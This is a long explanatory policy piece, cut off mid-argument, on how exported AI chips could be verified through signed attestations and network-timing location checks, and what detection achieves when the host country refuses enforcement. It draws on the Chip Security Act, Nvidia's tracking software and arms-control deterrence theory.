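# Detecting AI chip violations in a country that blocks enforcement

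## What does it mean to detect a violation that nobody can stop?

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Data centres hold thousands of them, and governments now treat the advanced ones as strategic goods. Since October 2022, American companies have typically needed an export licence to sell such chips to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. A licence binds the parties to a sale, but it is much harder to see what happens to the chip afterwards, in a building in another country.

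One proposed way to detect violations is to have each chip send an outsider a signed statement of what it is and roughly where it is. If the statement is wrong or never arrives, the outsider has some reason to suspect a violation. But even proof of a violation doesn't stop it. If the government won't admit inspectors, seize hardware or prosecute anyone, the violation can continue for years after it becomes public.

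The signed statement is an *attestation*. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip, the chip uses the key to sign a claim about its identity or configuration, and an outsider can check that the signature came from that chip. The technique is already in commercial use. *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill of that name, notes that Nvidia markets it to customers who compute on confidential data. A *delay-based location check* also estimates the chip's position by timing its signed reply to a trusted server, with a resolution that the explainer puts at about 50 miles. An expected attestation that does not arrive is a *missed report*, whether the cause is smuggling, a broken cable, or something else.

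A chip's signed reports might reveal violations of rules about where the chip is, who uses it or what it is used for. A location limit is the simplest, and is broken when the chip is not at the site named in its licence. Violations of a limit on users are harder to detect from the chip, because its signature identifies the chip but not who is renting it. A limit on computation might cap how much processing a customer does, or forbid a kind of work such as training very large models.

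American policy first focused on where chips are and has been moving toward who uses them and for what. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott opens the 3 December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips may be exactly where their licences allow them to be. Commerce had responded on 16 November with an interim rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to those three countries, Brazil or Indonesia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland describes the rule as a first step toward keeping Chinese firms off clusters that could train advanced models.

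### An invented case in two versions

Suppose Commerce licenses 20,000 advanced chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, for use at that site by approved customers only.

In version A, somebody moves 10,000 of the chips to Shenzhen, and the Chinese government refuses to act. In version B, all 20,000 chips stay in their racks, but a prohibited user takes them over, and the Malaysian government refuses to act. The case is made up, and the conduct of both governments is an assumption, not a forecast.

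The *host state* is the country where the chips physically run. In version A that is China for the chips that moved and Malaysia for the 10,000 left behind, so investigators may well find that one government is willing to open its customs records while the other refuses to talk to them. In version B there is no second government that might cooperate. The *operator* is the company or agency that runs the data centre and controls the machines around the chips.

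*Detection* means learning, with stated confidence, that someone has probably broken a rule. *Attribution* means establishing which person, company or state is responsible. A *local remedy* stops the violation where it happens, for instance by seizing or disabling the chips. An *outside remedy* is a penalty or precaution applied outside the host country, such as sanctions or an end to further sales.

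Detecting a violation often doesn't lead to attributing it, and attributing it often doesn't lead to stopping it. In version A, suppose 10,000 chips stop responding and one of them later signs a reply whose timing rules out Malaysia. This is strong detection, but it leaves open whether the operator sold the chips, an employee stole them or a shipping agent rerouted the crates. If investigators then find that an employee stole them, they have attribution as well, but the chips in Shenzhen are still running.

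A remedy can also come without attribution. Malaysian police could seize the crates at the port, a complete local remedy, without ever learning who ordered the shipment, and other governments might then see no need for a penalty. An outside remedy doesn't have to wait for attribution either. By June 2025 Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, on its "no sell" list, according to a government statement reported by NPR. That statement, made seventeen months later, still referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", and Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful. The November licensing rule goes further, since it restricts five countries without finding any of their governments guilty of anything.

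"Nobody can stop it" means only that no remedy is available inside the country. Outsiders can still use every option they have from abroad, though how useful those options are is a separate question.

### What an uncooperative host does

An *uncooperative host* is a host state that refuses or obstructs inspection, seizure, shutdown or prosecution after a suspected violation. The term covers governments in quite different positions.

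Some countries only obstruct inspectors. They delay visas, close certain halls or turn the team away at the gate, perhaps because the operator has something to hide or because they would refuse any foreign inspector on principle. This mainly deprives investigators of information. American officials investigating Megaspeed carried out what they called an "on-site, in-person, end-use check". An obstructive host prevents that step, which is the one most likely to settle whether a missed report came from smuggling or from a fault. Obstruction is itself some evidence of a violation, though weak evidence if the host obstructs every inspector.

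A host government may instead protect an operator that has broken the rules. It might let inspectors in and even concede the facts, but its police seize nothing and its prosecutors bring no case. Outsiders may then know all they need to about the violation, and they can still put pressure on the company through its suppliers, lenders and foreign customers.

The last possibility is that the government takes over the data centre. Host and operator are then the same party, and the company that signed the licence may be a victim with good reason to hand over its records. A penalty on that company would punish the wrong party. The evidence is also less reliable, because a state with an intelligence service now controls the network and the power supply and has physical possession of the chips. Version B is compatible with any of these hosts, and the usefulness of the evidence depends a good deal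 on which one is involved.

### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which would require checks for diversion of exported AI chips, is a current test of these distinctions. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. Cotton's version would give Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licence holders would have to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

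A longer version, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered on 28 June 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give Commerce more time and more choice. Commerce would have a year to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether an exported chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo (China is one) or any other that Commerce names. The mechanism need not be electronic. Periodic on-site audits would qualify, as would timing checks against a trusted server or regular declarations from a US-headquartered firm that keeps secure control of the chips. The amendment calls these declarations "attestations", an unfortunate term because they are a company's word and carry no signature from the chip.

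The June text also changed the reporting duty. Cotton's version required a report only when there was credible information of wrongdoing. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for checking and repair. An unexplained missed report could then be reportable in itself, but Commerce could also choose not to impose this duty.

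The June text handles version A of the invented case well. A timing check can easily distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, and an auditor who counts racks would find half of them empty. The text mostly misses version B, because no chip has gone to a destination of concern and none of the listed mechanisms would reveal who is logging in. It does ask Commerce to study ways of verifying whether chips have been "illegally diverted or accessed", and it lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's current end user, but that record would depend on what the operator reports. Cotton's version expressly covered use by the wrong user, but only if the exporter found out. A Reuters summary from early December, carried by The Standard, still describes a duty to notify the government about suspected prohibited users, so the final wording will matter.

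The June text provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. The clause does not prohibit Commerce from requiring such mechanisms, so the Center for AI Safety overstates it by saying that it "explicitly forbids" them. The same list of provisos leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers untouched.

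Even so, the drafting has clearly moved away from disabling chips. Cotton's bill contained no such exclusion. It told Commerce to study both workload verification and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a critic of the bill, took to mean degraded performance or a kill switch. The June text drops both studies and focuses on detection. Its own supporters say a chip with location software would keep processing AI workloads after a move to another country. Penalties would be imposed under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and in practice they would fall on exporters and others within reach of American authorities, not on a data centre in Shenzhen. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, objects that an early draft of the bill did not specify what enforcement would follow if end users faked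 their signals.

The Chip Security Act has moved quickly since the spring. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and Asianet Newsable reported the approval at the time. Its sponsors then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, while the Senate was deadlocked, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By 11 November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other chip-control bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed was adding to the pressure.

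On 3 December Senator Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach all three bills to the final package. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported the next day that the bills had changed little. As of early December 2026, leaders had not released the text and Congress had not passed the package. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

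The chip industry has opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) repeats those words in arguing against the bill. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that of course they could do it, but never put that in writing, according to Infobae's account of the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this rests on Foster's word.

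### A licence to run, and a condition of sale

Beyond location checks, Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a valid licence to operate. Press accounts differ on how this would work. Infobae reports that each chip would verify its licence before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת*, an Israeli report on the same interview, says the chip would need a licence to run at all. The difference could matter because a data centre that never goes online might evade a check at connection but not one at start-up. Foster's first proposal contained a similar idea. In May 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that he wanted both location checks and chips that refuse to boot without a proper export licence, and judged the boot lock much harder to build. The Chip Security Act adopted the location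 checks but not the boot lock.

Under the Act, a chip that loses its authorisation keeps working, and officials in Washington have a case to investigate. Foster's plan would instead make the chip stop working. This remedy would take effect locally without the host country's permission, at least as long as the host government, which has physical possession of the chips, can't break the lock.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing must use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software as a condition of doing business. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The software already covers more than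 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia had launched it a year earlier for customers to monitor their own machines, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU* reported at the time that the company dismissed talk of kill switches.

The requirement does not depend on Congress, and Nvidia can enforce it by refusing further sales. But it applies only to providers that Nvidia chooses to cover, and a buyer who gets chips from a smuggler has not agreed to it. If the Kuala Lumpur operator were covered, the software should expose version A fairly soon, because half the fleet would either report from the wrong place or stop reporting. In version B, the software would list 20,000 genuine chips at the licensed address, and the audit would find nothing wrong.

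## What can a chip prove when the host does not cooperate?

An inventory like the one Fleet Intelligence compiles relies on signatures from the chips. Nvidia or an official in Washington can check those signatures without entering the building, so a host government can't stop them by refusing visas. But the host government has physical possession of the chips and can disconnect them from the network. What the signatures prove under those conditions depends on what a chip signs and how an outsider infers the chip's location from the signature.

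### How attestation works

Attestation begins with a challenge, a long random number that an outside server, the *verifier*, sends to the chip. The verifier picks a new number each time so that a recorded reply to an earlier challenge won't work.

A small security processor on the chip then computes a *hash* of the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and of the configuration settings. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a longer file, and changing one character of the file changes the whole string. The verifier keeps the hashes of approved firmware, so it can recognise an altered version without receiving a copy.

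Next, the chip joins the random number to the measurement and signs the pair with its secret key, the *device key*. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't produce signatures.

The verifier still needs to know that the public key belongs to a real chip, so the manufacturer issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular device. The verifier traces this certificate, usually through one or two intermediate certificates, back to a root key that the manufacturer publishes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that Nvidia's chips contain security processors that support cryptographic operations, and that a firmware update could probably add location reporting.

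If every step succeeds, the verifier knows that something holding the key of one particular chip signed the measurement after the verifier sent the challenge. This is much better evidence of identity than a label. In the American case against employees of the server maker Super Micro, smugglers allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. A dummy server would fail the first challenge because it has no device key.

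A signed reply is also better evidence than unsigned data. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's advanced B300 processors through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet, at network addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports Lava's caveats that the traffic could have passed through China while the hardware was elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish an export violation. Signed replies to fresh challenges would have identified the chips, but locating them would have required some further test.

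Even a full attestation does not show who is using the chip or for what. Two chips with the same firmware can return identical measurements while one translates text and the other trains a model for a prohibited customer. Some systems also measure the software that a customer loads, which could reveal more about use, but only if the operator runs the chip in that mode and the outsider knows what the measured software does. An operator hiding a violation has little reason to help with either.

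### Timing the reply

The location check adds a time measurement to the attestation. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares inspections (in person, by mail and by video), inventory software and geolocation on four criteria: whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four. Feldgoise discusses the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* Satellite positioning fails the security criterion, and IAPS cites researchers who built, for about $200, a device that fakes GPS signals.

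The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Even so, CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably combine timing with a small number of inspections, which an uncooperative host would block.

The timing check can show only that a chip is somewhere within a circle around a server, and that circle is often huge. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), drawing on coverage in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares the American plan to Apple's Find My, but Find My locates a lost phone more precisely, as a point on a map.

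The size of the circle follows from one formula. The server starts its clock when it sends the challenge and stops it when the signed reply arrives. The signal has to cover the distance twice, and no signal in a cable travels faster than light does in glass. Therefore:

*distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2*

Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows about 100 kilometres of distance. If a reply takes 8 milliseconds and the chip spent 1 of those computing its signature, the chip is at most 700 kilometres away.

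The server can do all the timekeeping, so a false clock in the chip makes no difference. For processing time, a verifier should subtract only the least time in which anyone could produce the signature. If it subtracts 3 milliseconds and the operator finds a way to sign in 1, the circle comes out 200 kilometres too small and the chip may be outside it. Subtracting nothing is safest, though it makes the circle slightly larger.

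Timing and signature only work together. Any computer near the server could reply if no signature were required, and without a fresh challenge, the operator could have the chip sign replies in advance and store them on a computer near the server. When the verifier requires a signed reply to a fresh challenge, an operator who has moved the chip must forward the challenge to the new site and wait for the reply, which adds to the measured response time.

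Real networks are slower than the formula assumes, because cables bend and traffic takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that goes through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, travelling about 11,050 kilometres when the direct distance is about 7,500. Detours lengthen the time, so the calculated maximum distance is still valid but rules out fewer places. In the same paper's data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds. That allows a distance of up to 35,600 kilometres, which rules out nowhere on Earth, since no two places are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart.

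### Version A, timed from Singapore and Hong Kong

In version A of the invented case, 10,000 of the 20,000 chips licensed for Kuala Lumpur end up in Shenzhen. Suppose the verifier has one server in Singapore, roughly 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur and 2,600 from Shenzhen, and another in Hong Kong, about 30 kilometres from Shenzhen and 2,500 from Kuala Lumpur. The distances are real, but the reply times below are made up to fit them.

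A chip still in its licensed building in Kuala Lumpur replies to a query from Singapore in 8 milliseconds. Even if all of that time is counted as travel time, the chip must be within 800 kilometres of Singapore. That area includes peninsular Malaysia, much of Sumatra and a corner of Borneo, but no part of the Chinese mainland, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen. It could still be outside the licensed building, since a chip in a Singapore warehouse could reply in the same time. The reply is therefore enough to check a rule about forbidden countries, but a licence for a single site needs more evidence.

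A chip in Shenzhen can't reply to Singapore in under 26 milliseconds by fibre, and on an ordinary route it might take 38. A chip that replies in 38 milliseconds could be anywhere within 3,800 kilometres of Singapore, an area that includes both Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur. The verifier can no longer prove compliance, but it can't prove a violation either, because a congested cable in Malaysia could cause the same delay.

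IAPS gives a similar example using real network measurements. A data centre in Tokyo reaches a server in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts it at most 933 kilometres from the server and makes a location in China implausible. The one-way time from Shanghai is 24.24 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 kilometres. In that case, the paper concludes only that it can't rule out China and that somebody should investigate further. Feldgoise likewise describes the results of location checks as leads for enforcement.

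If a chip replies to the Hong Kong server in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of the server, and the only land in that circle is Hong Kong, Macau and southern China. A reply from Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds. A network fault cannot explain the fast reply, because faults only delay replies. A fast reply to a server near the forbidden site is therefore positive evidence of a violation, whereas a slow reply to a server near the permitted site only fails to prove compliance.

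The violator can easily avoid giving a fast reply, because whoever runs the network in Shenzhen can hold every reply for 30 milliseconds before sending it. The Hong Kong server then measures 33 milliseconds, which is again consistent with the chip being in Kuala Lumpur. So checking for fast replies in the wrong place mostly catches people who are careless or don't know that the server exists.

Although the added delay can hide where a chip is, it doesn't help the violator in Singapore, because it can't recreate the 8-millisecond reply that a chip in Kuala Lumpur would give. For robust evidence, a verifier should therefore test whether each chip is near a permitted site, rather than wait to detect it near a forbidden one. IAPS recommends this approach, with a hard limit on reply time beyond which the verifier treats the chip's location as unproven. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying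 Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the same point for owners, who could use accurate reports as evidence that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers.

A violator could instead speed the signal up by renting *dark fibre*, unused cable that would carry only its own traffic and avoid the detours and queues of the public internet. IAPS treats this as a serious weakness where the permitted and forbidden sites are close together, such as Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 kilometres apart. Ordinary network noise can hide a difference of 1 millisecond.

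Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen are much easier to tell apart. Even a perfectly straight cable from Shenzhen to Singapore needs 26 milliseconds, and a radio or laser link at the full speed of light would need about 17. A limit of 12 milliseconds at the Singapore server would therefore exclude Shenzhen, and even the island of Hainan, whatever technology was used, while chips in Kuala Lumpur could still pass easily. The think tank warns that limits based on the full speed of light may wrongly fail compliant chips, perhaps in more than half of cases. That would matter most for chips far from any server, so the remedy is to place servers near the chips.

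The servers also need protection. IAPS cites an experiment in which control of a third of the timing servers shifted a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometres, and a server in Hong Kong is within reach of the Chinese authorities. The verifier could also use a server in Taipei, which is some 800 kilometres from Shenzhen and 3,200 from Kuala Lumpur. A 12-millisecond reply there would prove that the chip had left Malaysia but not that it was in China, because the chip could be anywhere within 1,200 kilometres of Taipei, an area that includes Taiwan and much of the Philippines.

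### Copied keys and hardware fingerprints

The argument so far depends on the chip alone having its key. Anyone who physically possesses a chip may be able to compromise its keys, and a valid signature would then no longer show that the chip itself had replied. The fast reply to Singapore, which is the best evidence of compliance in version A, is the result most vulnerable to this.

How much this matters depends on who has the chip. IAPS borrows a distinction between three kinds of attacker. Some spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, some spend substantially and still want to avoid it, and "openly adversarial" attackers spend very heavily and don't mind being discovered. IAPS judges that imperfect checks would probably deter the first two. It calls for provably secure hardware or software against openly adversarial attackers, and does not claim that its own proposal meets that standard.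 A shell company that secretly moves chips is probably afraid of discovery, but a government that has seized a data centre and dismissed the inspectors may not be.

One response is to identify a chip by its physical irregularities instead of its key. Because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, chips of the same model can differ in small ways that software can measure. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel developed a proof of concept for graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. Their method recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy in what they describe as small-scale tests.

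This is promising, but a small test can't show how the method would perform on a fleet. If the method confused two chips once in every 10,000 comparisons, a test on a few dozen chips would probably record no errors, while a search for one chip among 20,000 stored fingerprints would return about two false matches. Checking a chip only against the fingerprint it is supposed to have would avoid most of these errors. Somebody would still have to record every fingerprint before export, and the fingerprints would have to stay recognisable as the chips aged. The host also controls the machine around the chip, so a verifier would need some assurance that each measurement was new and not a copy of an old one.

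### Version B, where nothing moves

In version B, all 20,000 chips stay in Kuala Lumpur and a prohibited user takes them over. Every report stays accurate after the takeover. The delay measured from Singapore is still 8 milliseconds, and the device keys are the same. The firmware may well be the same too, since the new user has no need to change it.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore assigns location, user and use to separate mechanisms. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. This objection is correct for version B, but the article's conclusion that tracking is largely pointless goes too far, because timing can handle version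 A well.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects more than a location check does. It gathers power consumption, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese account of reporting by The Register. The data are signed with the chip's built-in credentials and sent to Nvidia's verification server.

In version B, the power readings might help. If the chips used to run thousands of small jobs at irregular hours, and then all 20,000 run at full load for six weeks, Nvidia has reason to suspect a large training run. But an approved customer might be training a model too, and the reported data doesn't identify who is logged in. A new user could also avoid attention by keeping the workload looking much as it did before.

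Who does the timing also matters. An Nvidia official said that the software would use communication delays with Nvidia-run servers to approximate a chip's location, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. That fits the method described above if Nvidia's servers measure the delays. CafeF instead reports that the software collects the delay on the operator's machine before the chip signs it. If so, the signature proves only that the chip signed a number, and the operator might have supplied a false one.

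The method may also be less strict than a physical limit. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes simple latency checks that compare response times with expected values. Such a check would flag a chip whose response time had risen from its usual 8 milliseconds to 38, whether the chip had moved or a cable had been rerouted.

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Nvidia issues the certificates and runs the servers, so a host could allege that the company had forged a report.

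Evidence about use can sometimes come from outside the data centre. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue published a way to tell what type of GPU a developer used at the start of a model's training. Before training, software fills the model with random numbers called initial weights, and their arrangement depends partly on the processor that generates them. Traces of this arrangement can survive in the finished model. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that Depue's results agreed with the developers' statements for all 24 models he checked, and that six models from four Chinese companies carried traces of Blackwell, Nvidia's latest generation. He reproduced 445 rows of one DeepSeek model's initial weights exactly with a Blackwell B300, but not with an older H100.

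The method works without help from the host or the chip, but it identifies only the type of processor, and only after the developer publishes the model. A company that rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia would leave the same traces as one that bought them from a smuggler in Shenzhen. In version B, the method might show that the prohibited user had trained a model on advanced chips somewhere, but it could not tie the model to the racks in Kuala Lumpur.

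### When the reports stop

A violator who can't give the right answer may prefer to give none. IAPS lists chips that stop reporting among those that regulators should regard as suspicious. How suspicious they should be is a question for Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

*odds of diversion afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of silence if diverted ÷ chance of silence if not diverted)*

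The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. If silence is ten times as likely after a diversion as without one, the odds of diversion go up tenfold. If it is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. (The accurate reports in version B have a ratio close to 1, and this is why they reveal nothing.)

The numbers in this example are assumed. Before any report goes missing, the verifier puts the chance of diversion at 1 in 200, both for a single chip and for a block of 10,000. A diverted chip or block stops reporting 90% of the time. On a given day, one in 20 chips that have not been diverted fails to report because of maintenance, a fault or a loose cable. On one day in 200, a network outage or other event unrelated to diversion stops the whole block from reporting. The chance that such an event begins and then lasts for 30 days is 1 in 5,000.

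| What goes silent | Chance if diverted | Chance if innocent | Probability of diversion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for a day | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| 10,000 chips for a day | 90% | 0.5% | 47% |
| 10,000 chips for 30 days | 90% | 0.02% | 96% |

A single silent chip is most likely broken or switched off. If ten thousand chips go silent, that justifies an urgent phone call, and after a month with no good explanation the verifier can be fairly confident that the chips were diverted. That confidence depends on the starting estimate of how likely diversion was, and it falls from 96% to 69% if the estimate was only 1 in 2,000.

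If 10,000 chips in one building fail to report, the missed reports are closer to one piece of evidence than to 10,000. The chips share a power supply, a network connection and a software update schedule, so one broken switch can stop them all from reporting. An innocent explanation therefore remains possible even if each chip has only a 5% chance of failing to report for an innocent reason. Multiplying 5% by itself 10,000 times gives a probability with about 13,000 zeros after the decimal point, but that calculation assumes that the chips fail independently.

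The verifier learns more by looking for signs of a shared cause. In version A, the other 10,000 chips are still reporting from Kuala Lumpur, which rules out a failure of the whole site but not a fault in one hall. If ordinary servers in the silent hall still respond, a cut cable is also unlikely. If one of the missing chips later signs a 3-millisecond reply to Hong Kong, it is too close to Hong Kong to still be in Kuala Lumpur, and the verifier hardly needs the statistics to conclude that it was moved.

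An uncooperative host can make a chip's silence uninformative by blocking every report in the country. Chips then go silent whether or not anyone has diverted them, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the verifier's estimate returns to 1 in 200. The verifier learns only that the host is obstructing, which it probably already knew. A government could give a respectable reason for such a block. China's cybersecurity regulator, for example, has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, TRT World reports. A block that predates any suspicion is weak evidence about a particular data centre, but the evidence is considerably stronger if the block begins the day after an inspector asks about missing chips.

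A rule can treat a failure to report as a breach, whatever the cause, but this gives the verifier no more information about the chips.

### Chips that are idle, disconnected or unknown

A chip without power can't sign anything, so spare chips on a shelf, chips in a shipping crate and chips in a hall that the operator has shut down to save electricity all look the same from outside. An idle chip that still has power and a connection can reply if the operator leaves the reporting software running.

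Disconnected chips are a bigger problem because they can still be in use. The chips in a training cluster need very fast links to each other, but not to the internet. An operator can bring the data in on drives and carry the finished model out the same way. The 10,000 chips in Shenzhen could do everything their new owner wants without ever replying to the verifier. The verifier would have only each chip's last valid report, which shows where the chip was at that moment but not where it went afterwards. If reports are due monthly, a chip can be gone for weeks before anyone has a reason to look for it.

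Some chips were never in the reporting system. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. If a chip left the factory without the reporting software, or its owner never installed it, no report is expected, so a missing report cannot reveal the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore separate monitoring known chips from searching for hidden ones, and argue that the search fails first as facilities get smaller. They draw on figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to identified buildings, although that effort targeted large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

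Satellites can help when the building is large. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips of the H100 class. If the missing chips in version A are of that class and all sit in one new building in Shenzhen, the building is right at this limit. If they were spread over four ordinary warehouses, each warehouse would be well below it. The verifier could then be nearly certain that 10,000 chips had left Kuala Lumpur but unable to name any address where they were running.

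## Can exposure deter a violator who will keep the chips?

Proof that 10,000 chips have left Kuala Lumpur comes too late to prevent the move. Exposure can deter the people planning it only if they expect to be exposed and to suffer for it. The strategist Fred Iklé distinguished between these two expectations around 1960, when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Nuclear testing resembles the chip problem more than most arms control problems do, because a country that secretly tests a bomb keeps what it learned even if everyone finds out.

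### Iklé's four responses

Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation study, that the risk of detection won't deter violators unless they fear that the consequences will outweigh their gains. His *After Detection* (1961), an article in Foreign Affairs, is the better-known version. He examined four possible consequences.

The first was a reaction by world opinion. Iklé expected little from it, writing that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". The injured country might also react politically, for example with sanctions. Iklé thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones and would be hard to sustain, because the injured country might have long-term policies it valued more than answering a past evasion.

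The injured country could instead take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. This is a weak deterrent, because a violator who escapes detection gains an advantage and one who doesn't is no worse off than before. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He had more faith in measures that go beyond restoration, such as a military build-up that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. But the injured country must then pay for these measures and risk a faster arms race.

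In version A of the invented case, restoration would still leave the violator ahead. The Commerce Department could cancel the Kuala Lumpur licence and stop the next delivery, but the buyer in Shenzhen would still have 10,000 chips that it was never supposed to get.

Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, asked whether this pessimism was still justified. Governments had many more tools by then. The United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, several treaties had their own bodies for handling suspected violations, and states could aim sanctions at particular companies. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator with North Korea, credited sanctions with helping change its leaders' decisions during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change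 of regime.

One reason he gives is that a violation may not threaten most of the countries asked to respond. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's weapons. The same is probably true of diverted AI chips. Washington may consider 10,000 chips in Shenzhen a serious matter, but a government that neither makes chips nor competes with China in AI has little reason to respond.

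*Deterrence by Detection*, by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, proposed using long-endurance drones to deter Chinese and Russian aggression by watching for it. The premise, as Janes (2020) summarised it, is that adversaries are less likely to act opportunistically if they know that others are watching and can publicise what they do. But the aggression it addresses is a sudden seizure of territory, and early warning gives allies time to respond before the seizure is complete. The equivalent for chips would be to find the chips while they are still in a cooperative port.

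David Trachtenberg, in an essay reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (2026), calls deterrence by detection "a mirage". He accepts that publishing evidence can help unite allies after an act of aggression, but argues it won't prevent the act if the aggressor thinks it will gain more than it loses.

### A model of the violator's choice

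Suppose that breaking the rule is worth *G* to the violator, after expenses, compared with complying. Let *p* be the chance of detection.

If detection leads at once to a shutdown, the violator gets *G* only by escaping detection, so its expected gain is (1 − *p*) × *G*. With *G* at $0.9 billion and *p* at 0.9, that is $90 million. A violator whose chips are seized also loses what it paid for them. For 10,000 chips, the expected loss from seizure exceeds the expected gain if each chip cost more than $10,000. Detection with a local remedy therefore deters quite well, even without a fine.

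If nobody can shut the chips down, the violator keeps the whole of *G* whether or not anyone finds out. Detection then adds only the possibility of a penalty from abroad. Let *r* be the chance that other countries respond once they have detected the violation, and *S* the cost of their response to the violator. A violator who cares only about the average result will comply if:

*p × r × S > G*
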